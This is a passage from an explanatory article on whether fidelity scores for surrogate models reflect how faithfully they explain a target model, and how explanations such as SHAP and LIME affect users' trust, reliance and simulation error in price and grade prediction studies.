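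For the comparison to work, the attribution method has to be able to tell correlated features apart, and not every version of SHAP can. SHAP gives each feature the average change in the prediction as that feature becomes known, over all orders in which the features could become known. The versions differ in how they treat features that are still unknown. The interventional version fills them in independently of the known ones. The observational version fills them in with values that usually go with the known ones, so learning the floor area also reveals a lot about the number of rooms. For a house with x₁ = x₂ = 1, the results are:

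| | Credit to floor area | Credit to rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional, target model f | 2 | 0 |
| Interventional, surrogate g | 0 | 2 |
| Observational, target model f | 1.01 | 0.99 |
| Observational, surrogate g | 0.99 | 1.01 |

The interventional version shows the mistake immediately, but the observational version gives almost the same explanation for both models, so comparing its attributions would wrongly suggest that g works like f.

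Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, found the same effect in health records. They trained a linear model to predict deaths from four features that did not include body mass index. The observational version still gave body mass index some of the credit, because body mass index correlates with waist size and other features in the model. In a test on loan data, they reset the features that each version ranked highest for an applicant to their average values. Resetting the features ranked highest by the interventional version reduced the predicted risk of default far more.

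The observational version did better when the goal was to learn about the world. Chen and colleagues simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and trained a model that tends to pick one gene from a correlated group. The observational ranking recovered more of the 40 because it also gave credit to correlated genes that the model had ignored. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that researchers still disagree about which version to use. Some recommend the interventional version for almost everything, while others object that it relies on implausible inputs. The choice is easier when checking a surrogate, because the goal is to find out which features f uses.

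Sometimes we can't compare the surrogate's attributions with the target model's. SHAP may need thousands of predictions for each input, which is too many if f is a slow simulation. In other cases, the two models have different inputs. *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models* (2026) uses a random forest as a surrogate for a language model that grades essays. The forest predicts the grades from measurable features of the text, and the paper states that the SHAP values explain the forest, not the language model. The language model takes words as input instead of these features, so it has no matching list of attributions. If long essays also tend to have a richer vocabulary, the forest could rely on length to predict grades that the language model bases on vocabulary. Editing essays to change one property at a time would be a better test, though it is difficult to lengthen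 an essay without changing anything else.

Even a perfect match between the attributions would only show how f works. Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that having both an accurate model and a faithful explanation does not justify claims about what causes the outcome the model predicts. If f predicts prices well from the number of nearby cafés, a faithful surrogate will include cafés, but opening a café might not raise prices. Oh and Jin accept that such an explanation can suggest a hypothesis if other evidence supports it or someone can test it.

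### Must explanations be wrong?

Rudin (2018) goes much further in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, arguing that explanations "must be wrong" because one that matched the original model completely would make the original unnecessary. If a surrogate agrees with the model on 90% of cases, it is wrong on the other 10%, and a user who can't tell which cases those are can trust neither the explanation nor the model. For important decisions, Rudin recommends using a readable model from the start.

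Rudin's main example concerns the reasons behind a surrogate's predictions. COMPAS is a proprietary model that US courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that race had an effect even after allowing for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of racial bias. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be non-linear and may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history. If so, the linear model could have matched the scores fairly well while relying on the wrong feature, as g does with the number of rooms. Rudin suggests calling such models "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

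The argument about the 10% needs some adjustment for regression, because almost every surrogate is wrong by some amount on every house. The error matters only if it is large enough to affect the user. Anyone who can run f can measure the gap on a particular house, and conformal bounds help those who can't. A poor explanation also doesn't show that the model is unreliable, since people can test f against sale prices without a surrogate. But the argument about reasons is just as strong for numbers as for labels, because measuring the gap more precisely would not reveal that g uses rooms instead of floor area.

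The usual reply is that useful approximations are common in science. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, gives the ideal gas law as an example. It assumes that gas particles do not interact, but at low pressure and high temperature their interactions make almost no difference to the quantities the law relates. Sullivan contrasts this with a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution which, to save computing time, assumed that pollution from roads spread only 5 kilometres, while pollution from farms travelled much further. This put too much blame on farms, and the Dutch health institute later dropped the assumption. Both models contain falsehoods, but only those in the pollution model distort something that matters for the model's purpose.

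*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) adds that users need to know where an explanation departs from the model. Gap measures can show where the predictions differ, but users who want to act on the coefficients also need tests of slopes and features.

This reply does not justify every surrogate. Sullivan finds that the leading feature-importance and counterfactual methods often fail the standard. Rudin's alternative is attractive when a readable model is accurate enough. Rudin reports that three simple rules based on age and past crimes predict new arrests as well as COMPAS does. But on the insurance data, switching from the network to linear regression would lower R² from 0.87 to 0.78, though a more flexible readable model might recover some of that accuracy.

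Whether g = 2x₂ is an acceptable approximation depends on its use. It is good enough for estimating what f would predict for ordinary houses, but not for an owner deciding whether to knock down a wall, or for a lender that has to state its reasons. US rules require a lender that refuses credit to name factors it "actually considered or scored". If the lender's model uses income and the surrogate uses a closely correlated feature instead, a notice based on the surrogate will give the wrong reason, even with an R² of 0.98.

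## What fidelity scores say about users' trust

Users may well believe a surrogate's explanation, but a fidelity score can't predict whether they will, because it compares the predictions of two models and doesn't measure how users respond. Yet trust is one of the main reasons people give for building surrogates, and Ribeiro and colleagues put the word in the title of their paper on LIME.

### Kinds of trust

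People can trust a model, an explanation of the model, or both. One homeowner might accept a surrogate formula as a fair account of how f calculates prices and still think the prices are absurd. Another might trust f because it priced the neighbours' houses well, without ever looking at the formula.

Researchers measure trust by asking users about it, usually with a questionnaire (self-reported trust), or by observing what users do with a prediction, such as adopting it or moving their own estimate towards it (reliance).

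Neither measure shows whether the model or the explanation deserves users' trust. A model deserves trust if its predictions are close to the true outcomes, and a surrogate does if it matches f in the ways the user needs. The gap helps assess only the surrogate, and it isn't enough for users who need to know f's slopes or the reasons for its predictions.

Suppose a user reads the description of house 6 and estimates its price at 350 thousand euros. After studying surrogate B, the user guesses that f will predict 340, as B does, but f predicts 400. The user then raises their price estimate to 390, and the house sells for 360.

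| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between surrogate and f | 400 − 340 | 60 |
| Simulation error (the user's guess about f) | 400 − 340 | 60 |
| Distance between f's prediction and the final estimate | 400 − 390 | 10 |
| Weight of advice | (390 − 350) / (400 − 350) | 0.8 |
| f's error | 400 − 360 | 40 |
| User's error before seeing f's prediction | 360 − 350 | 10 |
| User's error afterwards | 390 − 360 | 30 |

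The weight of advice is how far the user moves from the first estimate toward f's prediction when revising, as a share of the distance between the two. Here it is high, and relying on f made the user's estimate worse. If the house had sold for 400, the same reliance would have been sensible, but the gap would still be 60.

### Faithful and random highlights

To find out how fidelity affects trust, researchers have to vary fidelity and observe people. Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019) did this with a classifier in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*. They asked 327 participants, of whom 286 gave valid answers, to play a social media administrator who looks for offensive tweets. Participants labelled 15 tweets on their own, then labelled the same 15 with a classifier's help.

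The three classifiers were right on 97%, 76% and 3% of tweets. The researchers made the 3% classifier by retraining the best one on reversed labels. Some participants saw tweets with the four words that mattered most to the classifier highlighted, some with four random words highlighted, and some with no highlights. Each participant saw only one of the nine combinations of classifier and highlighting.

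To check fidelity, Papenmeier and colleagues deleted everything except the four highlighted words, ran the same classifier on those words, and counted how often the label stayed the same. The label was unchanged for 97% to 100% of tweets with the chosen words and for 72% to 77% with random words. Half of the tweets were offensive, so chance alone would give about 50%. The random highlights were therefore poor explanations, but they still carried some information about the label.

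The questionnaire had 19 items. The researchers measured reliance as the share of opportunities in which participants switched from a correct label to the classifier's wrong one.

| Classifier's accuracy | Highlights | Self-reported trust | Followed the classifier into a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | Faithful | 2.7 | 36% |
| 97% | Random | 2.7 | 17% |
| 97% | None | 3.0 | 6% |
| 76% | Faithful | 2.6 | 12% |
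| 76% | Random | 2.2 | 13% |
| 76% | None | 2.6 | 11% |
| 3% | Faithful | 1.9 | 7% |
| 3% | Random | 2.0 | 7% |
| 3% | None | 2.0 | 9% |

The classifier's accuracy affected users' self-reported trust more than the highlights did, and highlights never raised trust. Both random and faithful highlights lowered trust in the 97% accurate classifier, but only random highlights lowered it in the 76% accurate one. Highlights made no difference to trust in the 3% accurate classifier.

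The faithful highlights for the 97% and 3% classifiers had almost identical fidelity, 98% and 97%, but self-reported trust was 2.7 for the first classifier and 1.9 for the second. This difference is reasonable, because both sets of highlights deserved trust but only one classifier did. It also means nobody could have predicted the participants' trust from the fidelity scores.

Reliance differed from reported trust. Participants who saw no highlights reported the most trust in the 97% classifier but were the least likely to follow it when it was wrong. They did so 6% of the time, compared with 36% for those who saw faithful highlights. But the classifier makes only about one mistake in 15 tweets, so most participants had at most one chance to follow a wrong prediction. With about 32 people in each condition, the difference is at most about eleven people against two. Papenmeier and colleagues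 call these results ambiguous and say that the measure needs validation.

Participants also rated the 3% classifier as much less predictable than the 97% one, although the two always give opposite labels, so anyone who can predict one can predict the other. Asking people how well they can predict a model is therefore a poor substitute for testing whether they can.

A smaller study found no effect of fidelity. In *Impact of Fidelity and Robustness of Machine Learning Explanations on User Trust*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues showed 30 participants explanations of a model that predicts students' performance. They adjusted the output of LIME and SHAP by hand so that it either matched or contradicted a separate ranking of the features' importance. Participants reported about the same level of trust with faithful explanations, distorted explanations and no explanation. They made appropriate decisions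 more often with an explanation than without one, but its fidelity made no difference.

With 30 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Its behavioural measure, the share of appropriate decisions, also reflects skill at the task as much as trust. Older research on how people understand systems suggests that fidelity matters once it gets low enough. In a 2013 study by Kulesza and colleagues (cited in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*), people lost trust in a system when its explanations were too unsound, although completeness mattered more for helping them understand the system accurately. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) found that misleading explanations can affect users' trust in a model.

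### From labels to numbers

The tweet experiment is only a rough guide to regression surrogates, for several reasons.

Highlighted words don't include a prediction, so the researchers had to feed them back into the classifier to measure fidelity, and participants could not see the result. A regression surrogate produces its own number, so an interface can show g's prediction of 340 next to f's 400. Participants would then see the gap for that house without any statistics.

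When random highlights mark "the" and "on" as the reasons for calling a tweet offensive, users will notice that something is wrong. But a linear formula with an MAE of 40 thousand euros looks just like one with an MAE of 5 thousand. Papenmeier and colleagues leave open whether people would accept explanations that look sensible but don't reflect the model, and regression surrogates usually give explanations of this kind.

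Participants could judge the labels for themselves, because most people can tell whether a tweet is offensive. Since few people can tell whether 400 thousand euros is the right price for a house, the strong effect of accuracy on trust may be weaker for prices, unless users learn the sale prices afterwards.

Finally, participants can move a numerical estimate part of the way towards a prediction, whereas they can only keep or switch a label. Studies of reliance on numerical predictions therefore need a measure that captures partial changes, such as the weight of advice. Wang and colleagues avoided this need by converting grades from 0 to 20 into letters from A+ to F, which turned their regression task into classification.

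### The user's own picture of the model

After studying an explanation, a user has some picture of what f will predict. Write h(x) for the user's guess about f(x). The simulation error is

|f(x) − h(x)|

This is the formula for the gap with the user in the surrogate's place, so every tool for summarising gaps also works for users. The mean signed difference shows whether users overestimate or underestimate f's prices on average, and separate averages for flats and villas show where their expectations are wrong.

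The triangle inequality connects the two quantities:

|f(x) − h(x)| ≤ |f(x) − g(x)| + |g(x) − h(x)|

The last term is the user's reading error, the distance between the surrogate's prediction and the user's guess. Fidelity scores leave it out, though it can easily be the larger of the two terms. Suppose a three-leaf tree differs from f by 20 thousand euros on a house and the user reads the tree correctly, so the simulation error is 20 thousand. If an eight-term formula differs from f by only 5 thousand but the user gets the arithmetic wrong by 40 thousand, the simulation error is between 35 and 45 thousand. The less faithful surrogate therefore gives this user a better idea of what f will predict.

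People make more mistakes working out what a model does as the model gets more complex. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment in which 1,000 participants tried to work out a model's output for a given input, and how the output would change if the input changed slightly. Their accuracy fell as the number of operations needed to run the model rose.

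The simulation error can also be smaller than the gap. A user who checks a few of surrogate C's prices against f's will probably notice the constant offset and subtract it. This brings the simulation error to zero, while the gap stays at 10 thousand euros. Surrogate A's scattered errors are much harder to correct.

### Perfect fidelity and worse guesses

The most thorough experiments on simulation error used no surrogate, so there was no gap between the explanation and the target model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, asked people to estimate New York apartment prices with help from a linear model. Some participants saw the model's own coefficients, and the rest saw only its predictions.

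The model used either two or eight features. The two-feature version was, in dollars,

price = 1,000 · square feet + 350,000 · bathrooms − 260,000

All participants saw the same apartments with the same predicted prices, so any difference between groups came from the presentation. The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group with no model. For each apartment, those with a model guessed the model's prediction, saw the actual prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the sale price.

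People who saw the two-feature formula had the smallest simulation errors. People who saw all eight coefficients had the largest, and their errors were on average even larger than those of people who saw no coefficients. The errors of the best and worst groups differed by $129,000, for apartments that sold for $1.2 million on average. Both formulas had perfect fidelity, so the difference came entirely from how well people could use them.

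Understanding the model better did not make people rely on it more. On ordinary apartments, the group with the two-feature formula followed the predictions no more closely than the group with the eight-feature black box. The formula group reported slightly more confidence in the predictions, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale, but this difference disappeared when Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues repeated the experiment with 750 new participants and apartment prices a tenth as high.

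The third experiment, with 1,000 new participants, used the weight of advice instead. The average was between 0.55 and 0.64 in every group, and the researchers' planned comparison again showed no significant difference. When both versions of the model were combined, however, the overall effect of showing coefficients was significant. The weight was 0.64 in both groups that saw coefficients and 0.55 in the group with the two-feature black box. Seeing how a model works may therefore raise reliance slightly.

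### When the model is wrong

Relying on a model is harmful when its prediction is bad, so Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also included apartments that the model overprices. One had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The two-feature formula gives 726,000 + 1,050,000 − 260,000 = $1,516,000, because it adds $350,000 for every bathroom regardless of the layout.

In the first two experiments, people who could see that coefficient were less likely to correct for the problem than people with a black-box model, even though one would expect them to notice it. Those with the two-feature formula estimated $1.48 million on average, close to the model's rounded prediction of $1.5 million.

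The researchers suggest two reasons. People who saw the formula had more to look at and may have overlooked the odd layout. They also predicted the model's high price more accurately, and that prediction stayed on the screen while they made their own estimate, so it may have pulled their estimate up. People who saw a black box wrongly assumed that the model would allow for the layout, so their predictions of its price were too low, which happened to make their own price estimates more accurate.

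A fourth experiment, with 800 participants, supports the idea that people had overlooked the layout. Participants no longer had to guess the model's prediction, but those who saw the formula still corrected the model less. When a message warned of the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, the difference between people who saw the formula and people who saw a black box disappeared. The third experiment had also found no such difference, perhaps because participants had already estimated every apartment's price themselves and so had looked at the layouts more carefully.

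So a small simulation error is good evidence that someone understands the model, but it doesn't show that they will use it well. Simulation error, like the gap, also depends on the inputs. An average over the ten ordinary apartments would not have revealed that people shown a black box misjudged how a third bathroom affects the model's prediction.

Measuring simulation error takes much more work than measuring fidelity. A computer can evaluate a surrogate on 10,000 houses in seconds, but few people will guess f's predictions for more than twenty or thirty. The two measures can be compared directly because they have the same unit. Suppose people who have seen some examples but no explanation can guess f's predictions to within 30 thousand euros on average. Anyone who simply followed a surrogate with an MAE of 45 thousand would then guess less accurately, whatever its R². A surrogate with an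 MAE of 10 thousand could help, and an experiment would show whether it does.

### Grades with and without a surrogate

In *Are you sure?*, Burkart, Robert and Huber (2020) tested actual surrogates on a regression task. Their 80 participants estimated the final grades of five students, on a scale from 0 to 20, and could revise each estimate after receiving a model's prediction. One group got predictions from a linear regression and saw which features raised or lowered the grade. The other three groups got predictions from a random forest. Of these, one saw no explanation, one saw LIME's explanation of each prediction, and one saw SP-LIME, which shows LIME's explanations for a few representative students. All errors in the table are distances from the true grades.

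| Advice | Model's MAE | Participants' error before advice | Participants' error after advice | Weight of advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 4.64 | 6.48 | 5.12 | 0.59 |
| Forest, no explanation | 2.90 | 6.32 | 4.51 | 0.42 |
| Forest with LIME | 2.90 | 6.01 | 3.70 | 0.56 |
| Forest with SP-LIME | 2.90 | 6.12 | 3.93 | 0.55 |

Adding a surrogate raised the weight of advice from 0.42 to about 0.55. This was good here because the forest was much more accurate than the participants. But people relied at least as much on the linear regression, although its average error was 60% larger. Each participant saw only one model and so could not compare the two. The regression's readable presentation seems to have led people to rely on it more than its accuracy justified.

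Participants also rated the explanations' usefulness from 1 to 7. The averages ranged from 5.35 to 5.55, with no significant differences, and the group that received no explanation averaged 5.45. A researcher with only these ratings would have concluded that the surrogates made no difference.

Burkart and colleagues do not report how closely LIME's surrogates matched the forest, so the extra reliance may have come from faithful explanations or from poor ones. With only 20 people in each group, the size of the effect is also uncertain, and the difference between LIME and SP-LIME is too small to favor either.

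### More reliance without better guesses

*Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart et al., 2026) measured simulation error and reliance in the same experiment. Its 236 participants estimated the prices of Dutch houses with help from a random forest, which the instructions called "the AI". One group received no explanation, and another received SHAP's feature contributions. The other two received counterfactuals, which describe changes to a house that would lower its predicted price by 50,000. One of these groups received point counterfactuals, which give a single value for each feature, such as a living area of 95 square metres. The other received interval counterfactuals, which give a range, such as 90 to 100.

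The experiment had three blocks:

1. For 20 houses, participants saw the AI's prediction and their group's explanation, estimated the true price, and then learned what it was.
2. For another 20 houses, they estimated the true price and guessed the AI's prediction without seeing it. They then learned both and saw the explanation.
3. For 30 houses, they chose whether the AI or they themselves should set the price. Better prices gave them a better chance of winning a gift card.

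The group with interval counterfactuals made smaller errors than the group without explanations in the first block and chose the AI more often in the third. The groups with SHAP and with point counterfactuals did not differ significantly from the group without explanations in either of those blocks. In the second block, no group guessed the AI's predictions better than any other.

Interval counterfactuals thus increased reliance without reducing simulation error, so the extra reliance can't have come from participants predicting the AI better. Röber and colleagues interpret it as trust. It probably helped participants, because they tended to make larger errors when they set the price themselves. The extra reliance disappeared when the researchers hid three of the ten features, and every group then chose the AI more than half the time.

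The SHAP group is the most relevant to fidelity because SHAP's contributions always add up to f(x), leaving practically no gap at the explained house. But these participants did not rely on the AI significantly more than people who saw no explanation, and they did not guess its predictions better. Counterfactuals make no prediction of their own, so they have no gap to measure.

### Showing uncertainty

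If a fidelity score does not build trust by itself, a designer might instead show users an interval around the surrogate's prediction. An experiment with a slightly different display suggests caution. McGrath, Mehta and colleagues (2020), in *When Does Uncertainty Matter?*, asked 190 people to estimate monthly rents in Cambridge, Massachusetts, before and after seeing a regression model's prediction. Some saw only the prediction, and others also saw a curve showing how likely different rents were according to the model.

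People who saw a curve ended up $49 closer to the prediction on average. This is desirable when the curve is narrow, because a narrow curve means the model is confident. But wide curves also brought people closer, and so did curves with two peaks, which put very little probability on the predicted rent itself. Only people with a strong background in machine learning clearly responded most to the narrow curve, and there were few of them in each group.

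McGrath and colleagues drew the curves by hand for the experiment, and the curves showed uncertainty about rents, not about the gap between a surrogate and its target. But if intervals around a surrogate's prediction have the same effect, people may rely on the surrogate more when they see its bound of ± 100 thousand euros. A designer should test this before assuming a wide interval will work as a warning.

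In this study, people who said they trusted the model more gave final estimates closer to its predictions, but they did not shift their estimates significantly further towards those predictions. Some of them may therefore have trusted the model because it agreed with what they already thought.

### What estate professionals learned

Explanations can also change what people believe about the world. Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023), in *Expl(AI)ned*, asked 153 people from the real estate industry to estimate listing prices per square metre for German apartments. The apartments differed only in their city (Frankfurt or Cologne), whether they had a balcony, and how many people in the district voted for the Green party. Before and after the main task, the experts stated how much each feature added to the price.

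During the main task, one group worked alone, one saw a model's predictions, and one saw both the predictions and their SHAP values. The experts' beliefs about each feature changed by €166 on average in the group that worked alone and by €165 in the group that saw only predictions. In the group that also saw SHAP values, beliefs changed by €299 and moved towards the values shown.

An explanation influenced the experts about 50% more when it pointed in the same direction as their earlier belief, and the difference was larger for beliefs they held confidently. For example, an expert who already thought that balconies raise prices was more willing to accept a SHAP value that confirmed this than one that contradicted it. People may therefore trust an explanation because it agrees with them, regardless of its fidelity.

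Participants also applied their new beliefs to a market the model had not covered. At the end, they all priced an apartment in the eastern German city of Chemnitz without help. For a district with few Green voters, experts who had seen SHAP values estimated €3,140 per square metre on average, against €5,141 for those who had seen only predictions. For a district with many Green voters, the SHAP group's average was higher, at €6,092 against €4,600, though this difference was only weakly significant. The two groups' estimates did not differ significantly in accuracy.

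These results make errors in a surrogate's coefficients more worrying. If a surrogate gives weight to the wrong feature, an expert who learns from it may keep using that feature where nobody runs the model or checks the surrogate. Perfect fidelity would not remove this risk, because a faithful surrogate also reproduces any errors in f about the market.

Explanations don't always increase reliance, either. In a separate experiment, Bauer and colleagues had 607 laypeople decide whether to invest with borrowers, helped by a model that predicted repayment. People who also saw LIME's explanations made the most profitable choice in 57.5% of cases, compared with 63.1% for people who saw only predictions. The explanations correctly showed that competitive borrowers were less likely to repay, which participants already believed. Participants gave this part of the explanation too much weight and ignored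 the total, overruling the model's favourable predictions for the most competitive borrowers 46.5% of the time, compared with 21.2% without explanations.

### Testing the gap itself

None of these experiments on prices, rents and grades varied the gap between a regression surrogate and its target model, or told participants how large it was. Röber and colleagues list the effect of explanation quality on trust as a question for future research.

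A direct test would keep f fixed and give each group a surrogate of the same length and format but with a different MAE, such as 5, 10, 20 or 40 thousand euros. The errors should vary from house to house, because participants could learn to subtract a constant offset. Only half of each group would see the MAE. Everyone would guess f's prediction for a series of houses, see the actual prediction, revise their own estimate of the price, and answer separate questions about their trust in f and in the surrogate.

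Participants who do not see the MAE might well trust all four surrogates equally, since the formulas look alike. If participants who see it trust the surrogate with an MAE of 40 thousand less than the one with an MAE of 5 thousand, printing the MAE next to an explanation would help people decide how far to trust it. If they trust both equally, printing the MAE does little to protect readers, though it is still useful to people who build surrogates.
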